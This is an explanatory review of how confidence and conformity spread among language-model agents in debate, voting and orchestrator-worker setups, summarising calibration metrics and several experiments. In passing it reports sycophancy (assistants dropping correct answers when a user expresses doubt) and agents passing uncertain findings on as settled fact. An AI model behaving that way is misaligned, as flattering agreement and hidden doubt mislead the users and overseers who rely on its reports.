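# How overconfidence spreads between language model agents through stated confidence and conformity

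## How language model agents share answers, and what confidence means

A language model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that has been given a role and a task and receives messages from other models or from tools such as a search engine. Developers increasingly run these agents in groups. Several agents may answer the same question and compare results, or a coordinating agent may divide a large job among other agents and combine their work. In both cases, agents use each other's output as evidence. That output usually carries some sign of how sure the sender is, such as a percentage, a hedge like "may" or "suggests", or the absence of a hedge.

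A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the rate at which its answers are right. An overconfident chatbot misleads its user, and in a group it can mislead other agents too. An agent that had the right answer may give it up after reading a firmly worded wrong one. Agents may also pass an uncertain finding upward as settled fact, so that no later agent has a reason to check it.

A flip is a change in an agent's answer after it sees what other agents said. Flips have different causes, and much of the research is designed to separate them. Conformity means adopting an answer because others hold it. Persuasion means adopting an answer because of the reasons given for it, whether they are good or bad.

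### Three ways of arranging agents

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set the standard form of multi-agent debate. Each agent first answers the question alone. The controlling program then sends each agent a new prompt containing the other agents' full answers, including their working, and a request to update its own. The program repeats this step for a set number of rounds. Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies of a ChatGPT model for two rounds.

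Du and colleagues give the example of a school maths problem about a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent reached a total of 225 gems by muddled trial and error, and another reached the correct 595. After reading both solutions, the first agent corrected its ruby count but got the emeralds wrong and arrived at 560. In the next round it agreed on 595. The exchange worked as intended, but Du and colleagues also noticed that their agents were rather "agreeable", which they tentatively attributed to training on instructions or human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn produced longer debates and better final answers.

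Agents in a debate don't have to read every other agent's answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested three layouts. In one, every agent reads all the others' previous answers, and in another, each reads only some of them. In the third, which is centralised, a single agent gathers the responses and writes the updated answer for the round. After the last round, a vote usually decides the group's answer.

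In a majority vote, the agents answer separately, without seeing any of each other's work, and the most common answer wins. Choi and colleagues treat this as a debate with zero rounds. The voters can all be copies of one model, because a model generates text partly at random and so can give different answers to the same question.

In an orchestrator-worker system, the orchestrator splits up a task and sends each worker a different part. It then collects and combines their reports, sometimes forwarding one worker's result to another as a starting point. Each worker sees only its own part and whatever the orchestrator passes on, and the orchestrator often sees little of the search behind each report.

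A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that doubt is lost there because the format takes a single answer, such as one query for a search tool or one value for a form field. Suppose a worker has to find the year a company was founded, and its sources split almost evenly between 1987 and 1989. It returns "1987", just as it would if all its sources agreed on that year. An orchestrator that assigned the question to a single worker has no other answer to compare the report with, whereas agents in a debate can at least see a rival answer and the reasons for it.

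### Getting a confidence out of a model

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available methods for measuring uncertainty. Three of these methods recur throughout the research on groups of agents.

The simplest way to measure an agent's confidence is to ask for it. The prompt requests an answer along with a number from 0 to 100, or a phrase such as "fairly sure", and this is called the agent's stated confidence. Asking takes little extra computation and works even with models that outsiders can use only through a company's interface. However, the number changes with the wording of the request, and models tend to give high, round figures. The agent also generates the number as text, just as it generates the answer, so it can write "95%" without that figure matching anything in the computation that produced the answer.

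A developer with deeper access can read token probabilities instead. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B serves as the model's confidence in answer B. In a variant, the developer shows the model a question with its own proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". Free-text answers are harder because "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them although they mean the same thing, and a long answer looks less likely than a short one simply because it has more tokens.

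The remaining method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and check how often its answers agree. If seven of ten samples give B, the confidence in B is 0.7. This method needs only the model's text, but ten samples take ten runs, and free-text answers must be grouped by meaning before they can be counted. Grouping is harder for agents that act in the world, since two differently written database queries may return the same result. A model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain by this measure.

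Agents normally pass each other stated confidence, because one agent cannot access another's internal probabilities. A developer can, however, compute one of the other measures and add it to the messages.

### Calibration, discrimination and two scores

An agent's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the agent is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact values. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means a perfect ranking.

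Two other scores, both better when lower, use the confidence values themselves. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The Brier score is the mean of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

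Suppose three agents each answer ten four-option questions, and each gets six right.

| Agent | Stated confidence and result | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60% on all ten (six right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Sorted | 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Inflated | 95% on five (four right), 90% on five (two right) | 0.325 | 0.336 | 0.71 |

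The Inflated agent's calibration error is 0.325, which is half of 0.15 (95% stated against 80% achieved) plus half of 0.50 (90% stated against 40% achieved). Most of its Brier score comes from wrong answers, because a wrong answer stated at 95% has a squared error of 0.9025, compared with 0.0025 for a right one.

The Flat agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a listener decide which of its answers to trust. Lin and colleagues stress that this can happen. The Inflated agent is badly overconfident, yet it ranks its answers exactly as well as the Sorted agent. A listener who knew its habits could read 95% as 80% and 90% as 40%, and would lose no information. No such correction would make the Flat agent's confidence useful for choosing between its answers. So an experiment that measures only whether agents are overconfident or well calibrated on average does not show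 whether their confidence can help settle a disagreement.

Real measurements need far more than ten answers. Expected calibration error also depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall, and these choices can change which of two methods looks better. The Brier score needs no bins, but it mixes calibration and discrimination in one number.

### One sure agent against two unsure ones

Three agents face a question with two possible answers. One says A at 95%. The other two say B, each at 60%.

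A head count gives B, two votes to one. Confidence-weighted voting, in its basic form, adds up the confidences of the agents that chose each answer. It also gives B, by 1.20 to 0.95.

Adding log-odds instead of raw confidences favors A. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and on this scale independent pieces of evidence add up. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1 and the log-odds 2.94. At 60% the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the log-odds 0.405, so the two B agents together contribute 0.81. A leads by 2.13, which is a probability of about 89%. Adding raw confidences gives 95% a little more than one and a half times the weight of 60%. Log-odds give it more than seven times the weight, because an agent that is wrong once in twenty times is much more reliable than one that is wrong twice in five.

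Now suppose the sure agent is overconfident, and its answers at "95%" are right only 60% of the time. Its contribution drops from 2.94 to 0.405. Although no agent has changed its answer, B now leads by 0.81 to 0.405, which gives B a combined probability of 60%. The two B agents together supply odds of 2.25 to 1, which the sure agent matches if it is right about 69% of the time when it states 95%. The group should follow the sure agent only if it is right more often than that.

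The sum also assumes that A and B were equally likely at the start and that, given the true answer, the agents err independently. Lin and colleagues point out that communication generally removes this independence, and that perfectly correlated votes, however many, carry no more weight than a single vote. If one B agent had copied the other, B's total should be 0.405 instead of 0.81, and A and B would tie once the overconfidence was corrected.

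### Following other people

Psychologists studied how groups sway individual judgement long before language models existed. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known experiments, in which college students said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one of the people in the room worked for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People matching such lines without pressure err less than 1% of the time, but the 123 real subjects went along with the majority in 36.8% of their answers. A single opponent had little effect (3.6% errors). Two opponents raised the error rate to 13.6% and three raised it to 31.8%, while larger majorities added little more. When one other person in the room answered truthfully, subjects made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority.

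Franzen and Mader (2023) replicated Asch's conformity effect in *The power of social influence*. They recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when correct answers earned money. The effect is easy to overstate, though, since most answers in Asch's experiment were correct and about a quarter of his subjects never conformed.

The subjects who yielded in Asch's experiments did so for different reasons. Some concluded that they must be wrong, and others went along so as not to spoil the results. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard called the first motive informational influence, which means accepting what others say as evidence about reality, and the second normative influence, which means conforming to what others expect.

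Deutsch and Gerard tested the difference between normative and informational influence by changing the social setting of Asch's task. Subjects who sat face to face with the majority made an average of 7.08 errors in its direction, out of a possible 24. Subjects who sat behind partitions and answered by push-button made 5.92. When the experimenters told partitioned subjects that they belonged to a team, and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47, although the lines were no harder to judge. Even the anonymous subjects without a team made more errors than people judging alone, which Deutsch and Gerard took as a sign of informational influence.

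A language model has no standing in a group to protect, but its training may still make it conform for reasons other than informational influence. Lin and colleagues cite Sharma and others (2024), who found that assistants trained on human ratings may abandon correct answers when a user expresses doubt, because raters reward agreement. A confident message from another agent that disagrees is similar to a user's doubt, so it may have the same effect.

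*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) applied Asch's design to 12 models with downloadable weights, using a text version of the line task and eight sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. When seven peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models switched to it in 13.3% of trials. That is well below Asch's figure, but the tasks differ. The rate alone is also not enough to tell whether a model treated the majority's answer as evidence or had simply learned to agree.

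### Four views

Researchers propose different ways for agents to share what they believe. *RECONCILE* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) has agents discuss their reasons and stated confidence to help the group recognise and adopt its best answer. Choi and colleagues defend voting on independent answers, because they find that voting accounts for most of the gains usually credited to debate. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) favour exchanging probabilities, which convey more information than an answer alone, provided they are first corrected to match observed frequencies. Shi, Zhang and colleagues want to change the form of a worker agent's report so that whoever acts on the result also sees the worker's doubt.

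If agents are no more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, showing their confidence in a discussion helps the wrong agent as often as the right one. The more readily agents follow a majority, and the more one confident or persuasive agent can sway the others, the stronger the case for having them answer separately. If agents exchange probabilities, the group may not be calibrated even if each agent is, because copies of one model tend to share their mistakes. It is also unclear whether agents can learn to distrust confident answers without ignoring a correct answer that only one agent gives.

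## The case for letting agents discuss and show their confidence

Discussion lets agents share the reasoning behind their answers, which a vote ignores. Agents make different mistakes, so an agent that has misread a question or made a calculation error can often find the mistake by comparing its working with another agent's. Discussion can also produce an answer that none of the agents gave at first, which a vote cannot do.

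Agents can't settle every disagreement by giving reasons, because a language model can write fluent reasoning for a wrong answer. Supporters of this view therefore want each agent to also show its confidence, so that the others know which agents to listen to. People show confidence partly through tone of voice and facial expression. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, cite research in which people made better joint decisions when they could communicate their uncertainty, and point out that agents exchanging text have to put theirs into words or numbers. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, argue that without such a signal, an agent that knows more about a question struggles to show that it does.

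### The first debates

In 2023 Du and colleagues tested debate with GPT-3.5. On arithmetic problems with six numbers, a single agent got 67% right, a majority vote among three agents 69%, and a debate among three agents 82%. On school maths problems the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. Each task had only 100 problems, so debate's four-point lead over voting in school maths could easily be chance, but its 13-point lead in arithmetic is hard to attribute to chance. Debate also took more computation, since every agent answered more than once.

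Some debates began with every agent wrong and ended with the right answer. Du and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard a problem about a 200 GB file that downloads at 2 GB a minute. At 40%, a restart interrupts the download for 20 minutes, and it has to begin again from zero. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes because it counted only the remaining 60% of the file after the restart. Bard made a similar mistake and answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT gave the correct total of 160 minutes: 40 before the restart, 20 for the restart and 100 for the whole file.

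Du and colleagues also found that their agents usually converged on one answer, but that it was not always correct. Even when it was wrong, the agents confidently affirmed it and noted that all the others agreed. When asked directly, they reported high confidence in every answer. Du and colleagues attributed this partly to the models' failure to express uncertainty correctly, and expected debate to improve once that was fixed.

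### Different models at one table

Chen and colleagues designed RECONCILE (2023) to provide both a confidence signal and more variety than copies of one model can offer. It put ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 into a discussion of up to three rounds. Each agent first gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. In the next round, it received a prompt that grouped the agents by answer and listed their explanations and confidence. The prompt also included a few human explanations that had corrected another agent's mistakes, to show what kind of explanation persuades that agent. The discussion stopped once all three agreed, and a weighted vote decided the group's answer.

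The vote used rescaled confidence values to spread out the models' mostly high figures. A confidence of 1.0 counted as 1.0, values from 0.9 up to 1.0 as 0.8, values from 0.8 up to 0.9 as 0.5, values above 0.6 but below 0.8 as 0.3, and everything else as 0.1. In the earlier example of one agent at 95% for A and two at 60% for B, the rescaled weights favour A by 0.8 to 0.2, as log-odds did. However, the same scale applies to every model, so an agent that reports 95% by default gets more weight than it deserves.

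On 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, RECONCILE reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for the best debate among copies of one model. A weighted vote on the three models' first answers gave 74.3%, so discussion added nearly five points.

Chen and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Accuracy fell to 72.2% when three copies of ChatGPT replaced the three models, and to 74.5% without the persuasive examples. Without confidence estimates it fell only to 77.7%, a drop small enough to be noise on 100 questions. Following the most confident agent did worse (74.7%) than an unweighted majority vote after the discussion (77.1%). RECONCILE is therefore better evidence for mixing models than for showing confidence.

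### A perfect signal and a real one

Confidence may have added little because the confidence scores were poor. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) tested this by comparing real confidence signals with an ideal one. Three copies of a small model, either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, debated for three rounds. The main real signal was the average entropy of the agent's tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The ideal signal, or "oracle", used the correct answer to give an agent a confidence of 10 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong.

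Yoffe and colleagues passed on each agent's confidence in two ways. They either wrote it as a number in the other agents' prompts or changed the models' attention, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The second method gave a confident agent's words more influence without stating its confidence to the other agents.

With Mistral-7B, ordinary debate averaged 53% across the tests. The entropy signal raised this to 54% through the prompt and 55% through attention, and the oracle raised it to 57% and 67%. With Llama-3-8B, ordinary debate scored 63%. The entropy signal added at most one point, while the oracle raised the score to 67% through the prompt and 72% through attention.

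No real system can have such an oracle, but the test separates two problems. The first is that the entropy signal ranked answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63, so even an agent that followed it closely would have gained little. The second is that the agents made poor use of a good signal in their prompts. Showing them a score of 10 beside one answer and 1 beside another changed average accuracy by only four points, though they had no way of knowing that the oracle's scores were perfect.

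### Debate with corrected confidence

In 2025, Lin and Hooi tested the prompt again with larger models and more careful measurements. In their method, ConfMAD, GPT-4o-mini debated with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Both agents answered alone, then took turns speaking for two rounds. Each message included a confidence score from 0 to 100, either stated by the agent or computed from the token probabilities of its answer. Lin and Hooi prompted the agents to pay special attention to these scores and to examine low-confidence answers further.

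Before the debate, Lin and Hooi corrected the scores with Platt scaling, which turns a raw score s into the probability 1/(1 + e^−(As + B)). They chose A and B to fit a separate set of questions with known answers. If the agents still disagreed after the debate, the more confident one decided the result.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. BIGGSM contains long calculations, BIG-Bench Hard contains mixed reasoning tasks, MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, and MATH contains competition problems.

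| Partner of GPT-4o-mini | Test | GPT-4o-mini alone | Partner alone | Debate without confidence | Debate with corrected stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | BIGGSM | 62.8 | 53.4 | 62.1 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BIG-Bench Hard | 71.8 | 68.1 | 73.0 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU | 76.3 | 82.0 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MATH | 60.0 | 53.4 | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Phi-4 | BIGGSM | 62.8 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 73.0 |
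| Phi-4 | BIG-Bench Hard | 71.8 | 70.9 | 73.8 | 78.1 |
| Phi-4 | MMLU | 76.3 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| Phi-4 | MATH | 60.0 | 73.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 |

Debate with stated confidence scored three to five points higher than plain debate in every row. Part of this gain comes from how the final answer is chosen, because when two agents in a plain debate still disagree, one of their answers is picked at random. The agents' own answers also improved. Llama's final accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, for instance, was 69.3% in plain debate and 75.0% in debate with stated confidence. Debate with stated confidence beat the better model alone less consistently. On MMLU, the debate with Llama beat Llama alone by about one point, and on BIGGSM, the debate with Phi-4 did worse than Phi-4 alone.

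Without Platt scaling, stated confidence did slightly better on MATH with Llama (73.0%) but much worse on BIGGSM (60.8%). Scaling normally leaves the ranking of one agent's answers unchanged, but it can help a pair of agents by putting their scores on a common scale, so that 80 from one means roughly the same as 80 from the other.

### Varied starting answers and trained confidence

Choi and colleagues proved that plain debate brings no expected gain in a simplified model. In response, Zhu and colleagues tried to improve debate by changing what the agents start with and how they respond to each other. They had five copies of Qwen-2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B debate for five rounds.

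The program samples ten answers and starts the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many distinct answers as possible. This raised the share of questions on which at least one starting answer was right from 79% to 91% with Qwen and from 74% to 90% with Llama. It can also weaken a correct majority. If eight of the ten samples are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the debate starts with both wrong answers and only three right ones, whereas a random five would contain four right answers on average.

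Zhu and colleagues prove that debate benefits from varied starting answers, but they assume that a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers rises. In their data, the number of distinct starting answers barely correlated with the gain from ordinary debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

The second change required training. An agent that stated confidence w, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, earned a reward proportional to log w if its answer was right and to log(1 − w) if it was wrong. Under this rule, an agent that is right 70% of the time earns most by stating 0.7. In a further stage, the agent read other agents' answers and confidence, and also earned a reward for a correct revised answer. At first the models learned to ignore the others and print only an answer. Zhu and colleagues countered this by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical", which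 encourages signs of engagement but doesn't guarantee that the agents actually consider each other's answers.

Their theoretical argument treats an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The belief in the right answer is its count divided by the total. In plain debate an agent adds one to an answer's count each time an agent gives that answer. In the confidence-weighted version it adds that agent's confidence instead, so that

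new belief = (count for the right answer + confidence behind the right answer) / (total count + total confidence).

An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a belief of 0.60 in the right answer. It then reads three right answers and two wrong ones. If all five come with a confidence of 0.9, its belief becomes (3 + 2.7)/(5 + 4.5), which is still 0.60. If the right answers come with 0.9 and the wrong ones with 0.6, it rises to 5.7/8.9, or 0.64. If those two confidences are swapped, it falls to 4.8/8.6, or 0.56.

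Zhu and colleagues prove that when confidence is positively correlated with correctness, the expected belief in the right answer rises as the discussion goes on. Overconfidence that is the same for every answer does no harm in their model, because only the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers matters. The model assumes identical agents that read every answer and weigh each one in proportion to its confidence. DebUnc's agents did not weigh answers this way when they saw confidence in their prompts.

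The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for a majority vote among untrained agents and for two kinds of trained debate, both with varied starting answers. In one kind of debate, the agents learned to find the best answer without using confidence, and in the other they learned to state and use their confidence.

| Test | Qwen: vote | Qwen: trained, no confidence | Qwen: trained, confidence | Llama: vote | Llama: trained, no confidence | Llama: trained, confidence |
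|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 90.8 | 89.3 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.8 | 77.6 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 78.1 | 68.6 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| MMLU | 76.4 | 75.2 | 76.9 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.5 | 35.3 | 36.1 | 29.0 | 35.0 | 35.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 85.4 |

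Debate with confidence beat voting on all six tests with both models, usually by one to three points. Untrained debate often did worse than voting, as on GSM8K with Qwen, where it scored 84.7%. The middle column for each model shows how much of the gain came from confidence. With Qwen, confidence added about four points on GSM8K and five on CommonsenseQA. With Llama, training without confidence was almost as good on several tests, including GPQA, where the lead over voting was largest. Agents trained for a task also have an advantage over untrained voters. Five rounds of debate take several times as much computation as a single vote.

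### Discussion in larger groups

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated discussion on a much larger scale, in more than 10,000 communities. A typical community had 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. In the main experiments, every agent in a community ran on the same model: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama-3.1-8B. The agents chose between two answers to a competition maths problem, or said whether they agreed with a political statement. Each agent had its own background, such as the solution to a different maths problem, and fixed links to "friendly" and "unfriendly" agents. Each message contained a position and one supporting reason, but no confidence score.

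In this experiment, discussion made groups more accurate on the maths problems than a vote on their starting answers would have. With all four models, more communities moved from a wrong majority to a right one than from right to wrong.

To explain the changes, El and colleagues adapted the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet align. Each agent's opinion s is +1 or −1. The probability that agent i holds +1 in the next round is

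P = 1/(1 + e^−h), where h = Σ wⱼsⱼ + g.

Here sⱼ is the opinion of neighbour j, wⱼ is the strength of that neighbour's influence, and g is the agent's own leaning on the question. El and colleagues estimated these values from observed changes of opinion, with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly links. The fitted model predicted agents' next opinions with a balanced accuracy of 75% to 86%, compared with 50% for assuming that no agent changes its opinion.

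They next estimated the influence of neighbours with right and wrong answers separately. With every model, friendly neighbours had more influence when their answer was right. Adding up the fitted values, a right neighbour carried only about 11% to 17% more weight than a wrong one, so two wrong friends would still outweigh one right friend.

The statistical model leaves out the content of the messages, so it can't show whether better reasons caused the stronger pull. An agent that was about to find the right answer by itself would also look as if its correct neighbours had pulled it there. El and colleagues suggest testing the cause by making controlled changes to messages and links.

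Discussion also strengthened opinions on the political statements, which had no correct answer. Groups running on three of the four models drifted to the political right. El and colleagues also tested newer models, in groups of 64 agents split between GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and their equation predicted opinions about as well. This shows how predictable those groups are, but not whether correct answers influence newer models more than older ones.

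### Confidence must be higher when an agent is right

Showing confidence helps only if right answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones. Lin and Hooi checked this in the MMLU debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4, using confidence computed from token probabilities. They looked at cases where one agent was right, the other was wrong and their scores differed. After Platt scaling, the right agent was more confident in 67% of these cases before the discussion (263 of 394) and in 57% of the disagreements that remained after one round (100 of 174).

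Without the correction, the share of cases in which the more confident agent was right fell from 61% to 27% (27 of 99), so following that agent at that point would have been worse than tossing a coin. Confidence can therefore be a useful signal at the start of a debate but mislead later, when many of the easier disagreements are over.

Training can strengthen the link between confidence and correctness. On a set of difficult questions, Zhu and colleagues raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama. Even after training, many wrong answers had higher stated confidence than right ones.

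Confidence can also help decide which agents should talk to each other. In *CONCAT*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined debates among copies of Llama-3-8B and scored each exchange as the sender's confidence if the sender disagreed with the reader, and as zero if it agreed. The score predicted which exchanges would turn a wrong answer into a right one, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86. Some of that success comes from scoring agreement as zero, since a sender that shares the reader's wrong answer is unlikely to correct it.

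Ma and colleagues also found that at most 17% of exchanges on school maths problems corrected a mistake. The rest left the answer unchanged or made a right answer wrong. Their method therefore groups agents by answer and lets only the most confident member of each group join the discussion. This saves computation, but it also makes the choice of speaker depend on confidence. If the most confident agent in a group explains a correct answer poorly, the others never see a better explanation.

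## The case for counting independent answers instead of debating

A group of agents can do better than a single agent without any discussion. If three agents are each right two times in three and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are right 74% of the time, so a majority vote is about seven percentage points more accurate than one agent. A debate that starts with several answers and ends with a vote can benefit from the same effect. Researchers who compare debate only with a single agent may therefore credit discussion with an improvement that voting alone would have produced.

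Discussion can also eliminate this gain. Suppose the three agents talk until they agree, and the answer they settle on is right two times in three. The final vote is then unanimous and no better than one agent's answer. Voting works because agents make different mistakes, but agents that have read each other's work tend to make the same ones.

### Voting and debate on the same questions

Choi and colleagues measured what discussion adds by giving seven tests to five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. They compared a majority vote on the first answers with the result after two, three or five rounds of debate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one agent, for two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' answers, and for the vote.

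| Test | Qwen: one agent | Qwen: debate | Qwen: vote | Llama: one agent | Llama: debate | Llama: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
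| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF (choosing the better of two chatbot replies) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

Voting was ahead on average with both models, and longer debates did worse. After five rounds, debate averaged 70.5% with Qwen and 67.6% with Llama. But with Qwen, voting's whole lead came from arithmetic and school maths. On the other five tests, debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%. Choi and colleagues also ran four of the tests with three GPT-4 agents, and voting and debate stayed within two points of each other. These results are better evidence that debate adds little than that voting is always superior.

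The comparison also depends on how a program reads the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues used Du and colleagues' method to extract the final number from each agent's text, debate beat voting on school maths by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they instead told the agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the improvement in early debate experiments may therefore have come from agents writing their answers in a form that was easier for the program to read.

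Debate also uses more computation than a single round of voting, so a fair test gives both methods the same amount. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares three rounds of debate among three small language models with a vote on nine separate answers. The two methods were indistinguishable on two maths tests and MMLU, but voting scored 2.3 points higher on CommonsenseQA. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), however, reports a slight average lead for debate among models with downloadable weights, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

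### Why the expected belief does not change

To explain why debate has little effect, Choi and colleagues use the counting model that Zhu and colleagues later extended to include confidence. In the original, each time an agent reads an answer, it adds 1 to that answer's count, or weight, however confident the sender is. The agent then picks its own answer at random, with probabilities equal to its beliefs.

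For example, an agent might put a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 2/3. It then reads one answer from a peer with the same odds of being right.

- With probability 2/3 the peer is right. The weights become 3 and 1, and the belief rises to 3/4.
- With probability 1/3 the peer is wrong. The weights become 2 and 2, and the belief falls to 1/2.

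The expected new belief is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, the same as before. Encouraging answers are more common than discouraging ones, but each discouraging answer moves the belief further.

The same holds for any weights and any number of peers. Suppose an agent has total weight W and belief p in the right answer, and it reads n answers that are each right with probability p. The weight on the right answer starts at pW and grows by np on average, while the total grows to W + n. The expected new belief is (pW + np)/(W + n), which equals p. A process like this is called a martingale. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which rises and falls but has an expected change of zero on each bet.

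This result is about the average belief of an individual agent. The accuracy of the group's vote can still change, and it falls in the following small example. Three agents each start with weights of 2 and 1, and each counts all three first answers, including its own. They then share the same belief in the right answer: 5/6 if all three answers were right, 4/6 if two were, 3/6 if one was and 2/6 if none was. The average over these cases is still 2/3, but a vote on the agents' new answers is right only 72.4% of the time, compared with 74.1% for a vote on their first answers. When most of the first answers are wrong, the exchange lowers all three agents' belief in the right answer.

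Choi and colleagues also prove that if the right answer is even slightly more likely than any other, the probability that a vote selects it approaches 100% as the group grows. This holds even when most individual answers are wrong. However, their guarantee applies only to groups of more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead over the next most likely one. With four options and a lead of ten percentage points, that is more than 400 agents.

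The martingale result rests on four assumptions:

- The question has a fixed set of possible answers.
- Agents update only by counting answers. They don't judge the reasons or notice their own mistakes on a second look.
- Every answer adds the same weight, whether it is right or wrong.
- The agents that an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. This holds for identical agents that all read each other, but it can fail when the agents differ or when each reads only some of the others.

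Confidence-dependent updating violates the equal-weight assumption, but the other assumptions can still hold. In the worked case, if a right answer adds 1 and a wrong one adds 0.5, the expected belief rises from 0.667 to 0.690. If the weights are swapped, it falls to 0.643 instead.

The other assumptions can fail too. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's own critique of the discussion to the update, and shows that belief in the right answer rises if training makes that critique favour that answer. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes that creative writing has no fixed list of answers to count, so the result doesn't apply there.

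Real agents fit the model only roughly. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and found it nearly flat on most tests, as the model predicts. But Qwen agents fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic, while Llama agents rose from 63% to 70% on arithmetic between the first and second rounds. Qwen agents also averaged 54% on arithmetic in the first round, compared with 81% for a single agent working alone. This suggests that reading other agents' work had already lowered their accuracy, which the model does not predict.

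### How groups lose right answers

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) looked for such damage among models of unequal ability. They formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each group debated for two rounds on 100 questions from each of three tests, and the researchers repeated everything five times. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after the debate.

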